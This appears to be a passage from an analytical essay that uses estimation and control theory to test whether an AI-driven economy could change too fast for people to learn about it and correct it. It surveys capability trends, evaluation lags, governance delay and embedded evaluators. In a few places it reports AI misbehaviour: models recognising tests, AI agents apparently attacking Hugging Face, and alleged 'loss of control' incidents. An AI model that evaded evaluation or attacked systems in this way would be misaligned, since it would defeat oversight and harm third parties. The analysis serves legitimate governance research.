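A larger τ makes v̂ respond more slowly. The learner adds v̂ to the ordinary correction from the prediction error, so θ̂ keeps moving at the learned speed even when the error is zero. As v̂ approaches the true speed, the lag disappears.

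This creates a loop, because v̂ moves the estimate and the estimate's movement determines v̂. The error stays under control if the effect of an error in v̂ on the estimate, multiplied by the effect of an error in the estimate on v̂, is below 1. For any delay h and any correction gains, a slow enough filter meets this condition. Yuan and Zhou prove that the error then converges exponentially to a range that is proportional to the parameter's largest second derivative, which measures how fast its speed changes, and does not depend on the speed itself.

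They assume persistent excitation and a smoothly changing parameter with a bounded second derivative, which rules out jumps and random walks. Their model also has no noise.

They tested the learner on a nonlinear system with two unknown parameters. The data carried no information during the second half of every two-second cycle. In the first test, the parameters rose at constant speeds of 0.16 and 0.10 per second. In the second, they rose faster, at speeds that varied slowly. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over the last 40 seconds.

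| Estimator | Constant speeds | Varying speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.155 | 0.385 |
| Based on an estimator by Na and colleagues (2021) | 0.105 | 0.278 |
| Delay-enabled | 0.00000002 | 0.009 |

In both tests, the conventional estimator's error equaled about 0.8 seconds of the parameters' movement, so it grew in proportion to their speed. When the data carried no information, the conventional estimate stopped changing while the parameters kept moving. The delay-enabled estimate continued at the learned speed, and its errors stayed close to zero. If the speeds had changed abruptly during such a period, the delay-enabled estimate would have followed the old trend until the data became informative again.

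### The price of following a trend

Since the simulations contain no noise, they show the benefit of learning the speed but not its price. A simple calculation shows the price. Suppose an estimator fits a straight line to the last n readings by least squares and takes the value at the end of the line. If each reading has noise variance r, the variance of this estimate is

2(2n − 1)r / (n(n + 1))

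or about 4r/n for large n. A plain average of the same readings has a variance of r/n. The line is therefore about four times as sensitive to noise, because the estimator has to learn the slope from the same data. Fitting a curve with a constant second derivative, which would also follow changes of speed, raises the factor to about nine.

With 100 readings and r = 1, the typical noise error is 0.1 for the average and 0.2 for the line. If the parameter rises by 0.01 per reading, the average also lags by about 0.5, while the line has no lag. The line is better once the drift exceeds about 0.0035 per reading.

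The extra sensitivity also matters when a trend breaks. If a steady rise stops, the line's estimate overshoots, and the error peaks roughly 33 readings later at about the amount the old trend would have covered in 15 readings. If the trend reverses at the same speed, the overshoot is about twice as large. After a single jump, the line catches up faster than the average but then overshoots by up to a third of the jump, while the average never goes past the new value.

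When the parameter follows a random walk, the line's error variance is about 27% higher than the plain average's, with the best window for each. No estimator can remove the error, and with r = 1 and typical steps of 0.1, even the best one is off by about 0.31. A parameter that rises by exactly 1 at every reading moves ten times as far per reading, but as long as the trend lasts, a line through the last 1,000 readings gives its value to within about 0.06.

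## The argument that an AI-run economy changes too fast to learn

The strong form of the claim is that people will lose the power to correct an AI-run economy because it will change faster than anyone can learn how it works. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no author who defends the whole claim, so the version below is a reconstruction that joins steps several authors have published separately.

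1. To correct an economy that has gone wrong, people need a working model of it.
2. Building such a model takes a minimum amount of time.
3. AI that improves itself shortens the time for which a model stays valid.
4. At some point, therefore, each model is out of date before anyone has finished building it, and no feasible learning loop keeps up.

A learning loop is the cycle of observing the economy, updating a model of it, acting on the model and observing the result.

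### Who has argued for which step

The first premise comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, cites Conant and Ashby for the principle that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. The model can be very crude. A bather can correct cold water knowing only which way to turn the tap to make it hotter.

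Ashby's work also supports the second premise. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes his result that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, and tests his requirements on language models that judge other models' answers. The results depended on how accurate the judge's reports were rather than on how many bits they carried. *AI Space Physics* (2026) starts from a similar limit: observers of an AI institution work at a finite rate while the number of running systems and the connections between them grow. The paper therefore proposes enforcing rules at the boundary, for example when a system acquires a payment connection, instead of making full identification a goal of governance. If that works, it weakens the first premise, because people could limit what the systems do without a model of their internal workings.

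For the third premise, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-sustaining progress in AI could compress generations of progress into short periods. But in the near term, it considers acceleration more likely in narrow, easily verified capabilities, with slow progress in messier domains. Much of an economy consists of messy domains, so AI progress could speed up far more than the economy does.

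The closest published claim to this conclusion is by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026). In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they define a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them, which widens whenever the capabilities grow faster than that capacity. They call the gap conceptual shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have enough margin.

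Others describe a mismatch of speeds but draw weaker conclusions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. They say this leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) also observes that regulators often respond more slowly than technology and finance change, and concludes that governance has to anticipate problems.

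Kulveit and co-authors (2025) are concerned with a gradual loss of human influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that incentives could draw the economy, culture and states away from human preferences until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen even if people understood the economy perfectly, so it does not depend on how fast anyone learns. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, replies that people will understand a gradual process much better as it starts to unfold, and could use powerful AI to respond. This reply assumes that the change is slow, contrary to the third premise.

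### An economy as a plant

To test the argument against the theorems, one has to decide what their terms mean in an economy.

| Term | In an economy | Where the translation strains |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (θ) | How strongly prices, hiring and spending respond to taxes, interest rates or a new AI system | There may be millions, and new ones appear |
| Regressor (φ) | The taxes, interest rates and amount of AI in use | Many of these move together |
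| Observation (y) | Published prices, wages and employment | The statistics may miss what has changed |
| Noise (v) | Survey errors, weather, strikes | Some errors are systematic or deliberate |
| Excitation | Enough variation in policy and conditions to separate their effects | Governments seldom vary policy just to learn |
| Drift | Change in the responses between observations | It may depend on the economy's own state and on policy |

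Excitation is often poor. If a government raises spending only in recessions, its records cannot separate the effect of the spending from that of the recession, however many years they cover. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over transport while workers go on picking and packing. The occupation survives, but its tasks change. Employment statistics record whether somebody has a job but generally not what the job consists of, so the change leaves little trace in them. Similarly, a change in how a system responds to its input can go unnoticed while the input stays constant.

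The theorems also assume that the plant does not respond to being measured, but firms do. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that when regulators sort AI systems into risk categories, companies redesign, split up or rebrand their systems to fit categories with lighter rules, so the classification changes what it was meant to describe. Some AI models also react to measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Averaging more measurements does not remove these errors, just as it would not correct a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

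Even honest data may carry less information than their volume suggests. Bengio and colleagues point out that applications in many sectors are built on a few models, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Reports from a thousand firms that use the same model are therefore far from independent.

The form of the model being identified can change too. Some rules use thresholds for training computing power to decide which requirements apply to an AI model. Developers have since found ways to improve results by using more computing power when the model is running, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make such thresholds less effective. In identification terms, the regressor now omits a quantity that matters, and tracking the old coefficients more closely does not add it.

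### How long a model takes and how long it lasts

Learning theory can make the second and third premises exact. Suppose observers want the probabilities of k outcomes to within an error of ε. They get f independent observations a day, and the probabilities move by at most δ a day. Leaving out constant factors, they need about k/ε² observations, which takes k/(ε²f) days. The oldest of those observations stays accurate to within ε for about ε/δ days. The model is ready in time only if the first period is shorter than the second, which means

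δ/f < ε³/k

The left side is the drift per observation, and the right side is the same kind of limit that Barve and Long proved for classifiers, with the number of outcomes in place of the VC dimension.

The reconstruction is therefore right that there is a crossing point. If the tolerated error and the rate of observation stay fixed, and the change is unpredictable and accumulates, then no estimator can stay within the tolerated error once change is fast enough. But the crossing point depends on both the tolerated error and the rate of observation. Tolerating twice the error allows eight times the drift. And if an economy changes ten times as fast but observations also arrive ten times as fast, the drift per observation and the error floor stay the same.

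The argument is strongest if the rate of observation stays fixed while the economy speeds up. Suppose a statistics office samples 100,000 purchases a day at random and sorts them into ten sectors, while up to 1% of all spending may move between sectors each day. The table applies the error bound for a simple count, from Mazzetto and Upfal's analysis, as this economy speeds up and the office's sampling rate stays the same. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

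| Speed of change | Time in which spending could shift completely | Best window | Average error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 63,000 purchases (15 hours) | 0.9 percentage points |
| 10 | 10 days | 14,000 purchases (3 hours) | 2 points |
| 100 | 1 day | 2,900 purchases (42 minutes) | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 630 purchases (9 minutes) | 9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9 seconds | 6 purchases | no better than guessing equal shares |

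Tenfold drift multiplies the cube-root floor by about 2.15, and thousandfold drift multiplies it by ten. At much higher speeds the floor levels off, as in the last row. The error grows even more slowly when the change behaves like a random walk. Running the economy ten times as fast then makes the variance of each step ten times as large, which multiplies the typical error by about 1.8.

The number of things to be learned matters as much as the speed of change. If the same office wanted the shares of a million products, the bound at the original speed would be about 44 points. An AI economy could therefore become hard to learn by adding products, firms and kinds of contract, even if no single share moved faster. Broad totals would remain easy to follow long after the details had become unknowable. Whether those totals are enough depends on what people need to correct.

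### Governance lag

Those error bounds assume that each observation reaches the observer immediately. In an economy, observations arrive late, and acting on them takes more time. Liu calls the resulting delay governance lag and presents it as a form of the older "pacing problem", in which law falls behind technology. Liu divides governance lag into three parts.

Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable obligation, a formal review or funded support, but not a public statement or preliminary consultation. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected. Liu adds that durations alone can mislead. A sector may respond quickly to the robots it knows about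 even though only a small share of its robots are reported.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of similar stages (sensing, deciding and intervening). The loop can fail because indicators lag or because there is too little time to react. It applies to any goal, and they stress that losing control at one level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one.

Delay matters more than the cube-root law suggests, because the error it causes grows in direct proportion to the economy's speed. In the invented economy, figures published 30 days late could be wrong by up to 30 points, compared with less than one point for figures available immediately. If the economy ran ten times as fast, month-old figures could be entirely out of date. Sampling more purchases would not help, because the samples would still miss what happened after sampling stopped. To keep the error constant, the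 delay would have to shrink in the same proportion as the economy sped up.

This is the theory's best support for the second premise, and it rests on how institutions work. No theorem sets a minimum time for publishing a statistic or passing a law. Liu says governance lag can be "bounded and reduced", and notes that physical deployment may be slow because robots need capital, safety certification and integration into each site. How long the delays are now and how fast AI is changing have to be measured.

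### When falling behind becomes failure

A poor estimate is a cost, but the argument needs a stronger result, namely that correction stops working. For that, errors have to compound.

If a harm doubles every 12 months and the response takes 24 months, the harm reaches four times its original size before the response arrives. If the process runs ten times as fast and the response still takes 24 months, the harm doubles 20 times and grows about a millionfold. These figures depend on an assumed growth rate, but they show how differently an unstable process behaves from the statistics office's error, which only doubled at the same speed-up. If deviations instead die out by themselves, a uniform speed-up makes both the disturbances and the recovery faster, so the typical deviation stays the same size.

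Guo's sampled-data theorem has the form this argument needs, because its limits depend only on Lh, the plant's growth rate times the interval between observations. If Lh is 1, one feedback law can stabilise every plant in the class. If the plants become ten times as fast but are observed no more often, Lh rises to 10, and no single law can stabilise them all. But the theorem concerns a worst case in which the plant's unknown motion can keep accelerating as its state grows. Prices, employment and output have limits in the short run, so the only question is how accurately they can be tracked.

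Compounding can occur even when the plant is stable on its own. In the simulations of *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an otherwise stable population of adaptive agents became unstable when the institution policing it reacted to old information. Agents with fixed behaviour stayed stable, and agents that learned were harder to destabilise than agents that only reacted. Gentler responses by the institution widened the stability margin but did not remove the problem. In an exploratory test, a regulator that learned seemed to turn runaway growth into bounded oscillations.

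In a shower with a slow pipe, the temperature settles only if the strength of the bather's corrections times the delay is small enough. A regulator who responds to an economy that changes ten times faster with measures ten times stronger, using data as old as before, multiplies that product by ten. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds a related limit in control systems that contain AI agents, where the tolerable rate of adaptation depends on how often the system switches modes, how long its decisions are delayed and how it restructures itself.

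### Drift that the system causes itself

The claim is distinctive because the economy would modify itself. In most of the models so far, the drift comes from outside the system. The steps of a random walk are independent of everything else, and in the plants of Minasyan and colleagues an opponent fixes all the changes before the run begins. An economy run by AI that improves AI would drift at a rate that depends on its own state. It would also respond to what its observers did, as firms do in Paz's account. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) mentions one loop that involves no regulator, in which models train on data that other models have generated.

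Drift that depends on the system's state is not always hard to track. Suppose a capability grows by 1% between readings. After a thousand readings, each step is about 21,000 times as large as the first, but the logarithm of the capability still rises in a straight line. If each reading is off by about 10%, a line fitted to the logarithms of the last hundred readings gives the present level to within about 2%. Self-improvement at a constant percentage rate is therefore predictable, even though the absolute steps keep growing.

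The difficulty starts when the growth rate depends on the level in some unknown way. A self-improving system keeps reaching new levels, while past observations cover only lower ones. Xie and Guo's plant also depends on its level through an unknown function, and feedback can control it only if that function is not too steep. Their function never changes, so a system that also rewrote its function would be harder to control.

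Drift that depends on the observer's mistakes can turn gradual degradation into a cliff. Take a single parameter, tracked with a constant gain μ, and suppose that between readings it moves further from the estimate by a fraction γ of the current error. Companies might cause such drift by moving activity to wherever the regulator's picture is most wrong. Leaving noise aside, each cycle multiplies the error by

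(1 − μ)(1 + γ)

If γ is 0.05, the error shrinks only when μ is above about 0.048, which means a memory shorter than about 21 readings. With a memory of 100 readings, which might be ideal for slow independent drift, the error grows about 48-fold in a hundred readings. An estimator that takes the latest reading as its estimate stays stable for any γ. So this toy model has a sharp threshold, but it rules out only estimators that learn too slowly.

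Some theorems still hold when the drift depends on the observer. Shahab and Miller's result on adaptive control covers every parameter history whose total variation stays within their limit, whatever causes the variation, though the limits the proof gives are tiny and a system that accelerates itself may exceed them. The impossibility results also hold, as they do for any wider class of systems, so no estimator can guarantee an error below the cube-root floor. Most of the reassuring results do not carry over. The proofs that a simple count comes close to the floor, or that an online controller has low regret, assume that the learner's actions do not affect the changes, and an economy that reacts to its regulators violates that assumption from the first observation.

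## How fast AI is changing and how long it takes to measure it

Published figures on how fast AI changes, and on how long that change takes to measure, describe two different systems. One is frontier models, the most capable at any given time, which replace one another within weeks. The other is the economy that uses them, which has so far changed much more slowly, at least in aggregate.

### A new leader every seven weeks

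The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took first place on the index 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model has led for as long as 100 days.

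Some of these changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points in October 2025, but the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro's score runs from about 149 to 152. Epoch also refits the index occasionally, and this can change which model led at a given time. Its July 2026 analysis still had GPT-5.5 Pro in front after Claude Fable 5 came out in June. In the data Epoch used on 1 September, Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 points, and no model released by mid-August had passed it. By then its lead had lasted more than nine weeks, longer than usual.

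A new leader is often only slightly better than its rivals. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey, gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, 22 points separated first from fourth place among the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, which means that voters would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth-place model's about 53% of the time.

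The turnover continued in the autumn, with new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Models that lose the lead stay in use, however. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, so a study of it could still describe a model in use after several newer ones have overtaken it.

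### A steady trend beneath the turnover

While the leaders changed, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose in nearly a straight line. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. The best models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data to late 2025, gives about 15 points a year.

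At 14 points a year, the index rises by about 1.9 points in seven weeks. The 90% interval for a single frontier model's score is about three points either way, or nearly three months of progress. Many noisy scores along a straight line still give a good estimate of the trend. In mid-August 2026 the trend stood at 164.5 and the record at 162.5, about seven weeks behind. Epoch's table extends the trend to about 168 in mid-November and gives a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174 for the next record.

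A change in the slope takes longer to confirm. The old and new trends differ by 8 points a year, so they take four or five months to diverge by three points. Epoch's report on the acceleration appeared in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. One of its two analyses dates the change to April 2024, and the other is based on the assumption that it came with the reasoning models five months later.

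### Tests that are too short

Scores on an index have no natural unit, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time human experts take. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and the length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

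In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a human at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 131 days since 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. In one year the horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and just over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

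The new task set covered the frontier for only a few months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or longer, so estimates above 16 hours depend on very few tasks.

The method of analysis also matters more near the limit. In March 2026 METR described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

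Models have also saturated other tests. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which measures whether a model can reproduce published research from the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Stanford HAI reports that evaluations their makers expected to stay difficult for years last only months before models saturate them.

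Benchmark developers can respond with harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun to track nine more benchmarks in the previous month and another 13 since. With METR, Epoch had just launched MirrorCode, in which a model works alone for weeks to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The best model scored 56%. But results from such a test take weeks to arrive, and a typical leader keeps its place for only seven weeks.

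A model's time horizon on software tasks is also a poor guide to its horizon on other work. In January 2026 METR noted that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If both horizons doubled every four months, visual computer use would be 21 to 27 months behind software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

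### Inside the AI companies

The premise that every model of AI goes out of date sooner because of AI itself depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the best evidence on that comes from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. It is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

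A share of the work doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Doubling the pace would require AI to speed up much of the remaining work too. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace as of September.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up.

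Figures for OpenAI show a similar gap between effort and results. Edelman and Emberson of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. In another Epoch AI analysis, Lee and Kwa studied contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which these contributors merged code that represented very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later, a doubling every six months. However, the two growth rates cover different periods and different groups of people.

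Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development are still too weak to sustain themselves. In these loops, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. If each round adds less than the one before, the process needs a continuing supply of people, chips and money from outside to keep its pace.

| What changes | Period | Change | Time to double at that rate |
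|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | Since September 2024 | 14 points a year | Rises in a straight line |
| Length of software task a model completes half the time | Since 2024 | Grows exponentially | 89 days, or about 4 months on later estimates |
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers | Recent months of 2026 | Grows exponentially | About 1 month |
| Days with very-high-effort code merged to Codex | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 2% to 8% | 6 months |
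| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads (self-reported) | February to August 2026 | Under 1% to 26% | Under 6 weeks |
| Share of US firms that use AI | Eight months to mid-2026 | 18% to 22% | About 28 months |

The fastest rates in the table cannot last. Anthropic's share would reach 100% in less than two more doublings, and spending that doubled every month for a year would grow about 4,000-fold.

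### Trials that end after the models have moved on

Researchers can benchmark a new model within days of its release. Measuring how it affects its users takes much longer, because researchers have to recruit participants, give the model to some of them and wait for the results.

Hong and co-authors ran a trial of this kind between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The worry behind it was that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use the internet and language models and one that could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

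Language models made no significant difference to the main outcome. About 5.2% of the group with the models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them, or roughly four people against five. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and co-authors pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

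Such a wide range is noise error, and the usual remedy is more data. With so few successes, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% only if the rate reached about 22%. Detecting a 1.4-fold improvement in the main outcome would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, about twenty times as many. A trial that large would cost far more, and it would probably take longer, which would increase the lag error.

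Between the end of the trial and early February 2026, four newer models led Epoch's index, and the best score rose from 150.0 to 156.2. The result was therefore out of date for frontier models before it appeared. It still describes what mid-2025 models did for novices, and it gives later trials a baseline.

METR's trial of software developers was quicker. Becker, Rush and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025, soon after the work ended. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

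METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked. Many developers did not want to do half of their tasks without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

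The follow-up suggested that AI now saved time. With AI, tasks took about 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial and about 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks and people were likely those AI helped most.

The experimenters tried to vary whether developers used AI, but many developers would no longer work without it. The data therefore lost what system identification calls excitation, the variation in input needed to estimate how a system responds. This is harder to fix than a slow trial, because publishing sooner does not bring back the missing comparison.

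### Jobs and firms

Payroll records and business surveys show a system that changes much more slowly. *No Widespread Displacement …* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Lambert and Schindler dispute that AI explains the fall in young workers' employment.

Payroll data arrive every month and cover millions of workers, but economists cannot easily use them to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that happened around the same time. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Interest rates rose steeply that year, and technology firms, which employ many people in exposed jobs, began to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The effects of public spending are hard to isolate for the same reason when spending rises only in recessions. Almost four years after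 ChatGPT's release, economists could follow the gap closely but still disagreed about its cause.

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI, which makes its survey one of the fastest official sources on adoption. Midway through the series, the bureau changed the question from whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function. The broader question counts more firms, so a chart or estimate that treats the two series as one shows a jump in adoption that did not happen.

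The share rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months on the new question alone, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That is half a percentage point a month, or about a quarter of a point between surveys, so a figure published two months late would be only about one point too low. The same delay in measuring frontier models would miss 2.3 points on Epoch's index and probably a change of leader.

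But the survey asks only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that uses it to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it to run whole departments. The share could therefore rise slowly while use within firms changes quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the data needed to track AI's impact, among other things, is struggling to keep pace with the technology.

### From an incident to its disclosure

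When AI causes visible harm, the first report can come within days. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. Detailed reports by OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood followed on 26 August. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *Fortune*'s August coverage.

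The public learned of the event in three days and of its probable source in about a week, but had to wait 44 days for an account of how it happened. That is almost as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

### What was out of date on publication

| Measurement | Data collected | Published | State of the result on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | Four newer models had led Epoch's index since the trial ended |
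| First developer trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Three newer models had led since the trial began |
| Developer follow-up | From August 2025 | February 2026 | No reliable estimate, because developers avoided working without AI |
| METR's enlarged set of tasks | Models up to late 2025 | January 2026 | Current, but a model tested in March reached its upper limit |
| Epoch's trend | Record scores to June 2026 | September 2026 | Current, with no new record by mid-August |
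| Census question on AI use | Every two weeks | Continuously | Current to within about a point, even if two months late |

The two randomized trials of particular AI tools went out of date fastest, because each result depended on the models its participants used. Trends and totals lasted longer, because Epoch's trend line does not depend on which model is best, and the survey of firms measures something that changes slowly.

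Most of the delay in the biology trial came after the experiment. Participants worked in the laboratory for about eight weeks, and the paper appeared roughly six months later. GPT-5, released during the trial, still led Epoch's index at the end of September 2025, a month after the trial ended. Results published then would have been at most one release behind the frontier, with no change to the laboratory work.

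## Ways to keep learning and control in step with change

Publishing a trial sooner shortens the delay before anyone can use its result but changes nothing else in the learning loop. Other proposals for keeping up with AI address the other quantities in the theory: the speed of change, the rate of observation, the error people can tolerate and the number of things they need to know. AI companies have already tried some of these on a small scale.

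### Observers inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, considers this too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model does not cover, and some models recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators who work inside the company during training can observe the model more often and with less delay, and can see how staff respond to warnings.

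Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR access in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The evaluators cannot see customer data, so they can learn how Anthropic develops its models but much less about how the models affect the economy.

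OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition Apollo accepted that bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

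In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seem free to talk to employees and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

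Conversations with employees matter because random reading is a poor way to find rare events. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If records of 80 incidents were scattered through a company's files, evaluators who read a random 1% of the files would have a 45% chance of missing every one. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents.

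More frequent observation is also useless if nobody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. At present the companies choose their own evaluators and decide what to do with the results.

### Letting AI do the learning

If AI speeds up the economy, it can also speed up the study of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If AI collects the data, fits the model and proposes a response, these steps can speed up along with the economy, and the economy need not drift more between observations.

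People do not speed up when analysis does. If a cycle consists of 20 hours of analysis and 10 hours of human approval, making the analysis ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 30 hours to 12. Keeping up with an economy that is ten times as fast would require a 3-hour cycle, so the 12-hour cycle is four times too slow. Anthropic ran into the same limit when human review became the bottleneck in its programming.

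The main argument for also handing over the decisions is that an AI that reliably pursues the aims people give it can act on a model of the economy that nobody else understands, just as passengers benefit from an autopilot without knowing its equations. People would then only have to track whether the AI still shares their aims, which may be easier than tracking the economy.

The objection is that the people responsible may be unable to use or check even an accurate model. They then face a second identification problem, in which the AI is the plant. This plant also keeps changing because AI developers keep replacing their models, unlike an autopilot, which engineers can certify and then leave unchanged.

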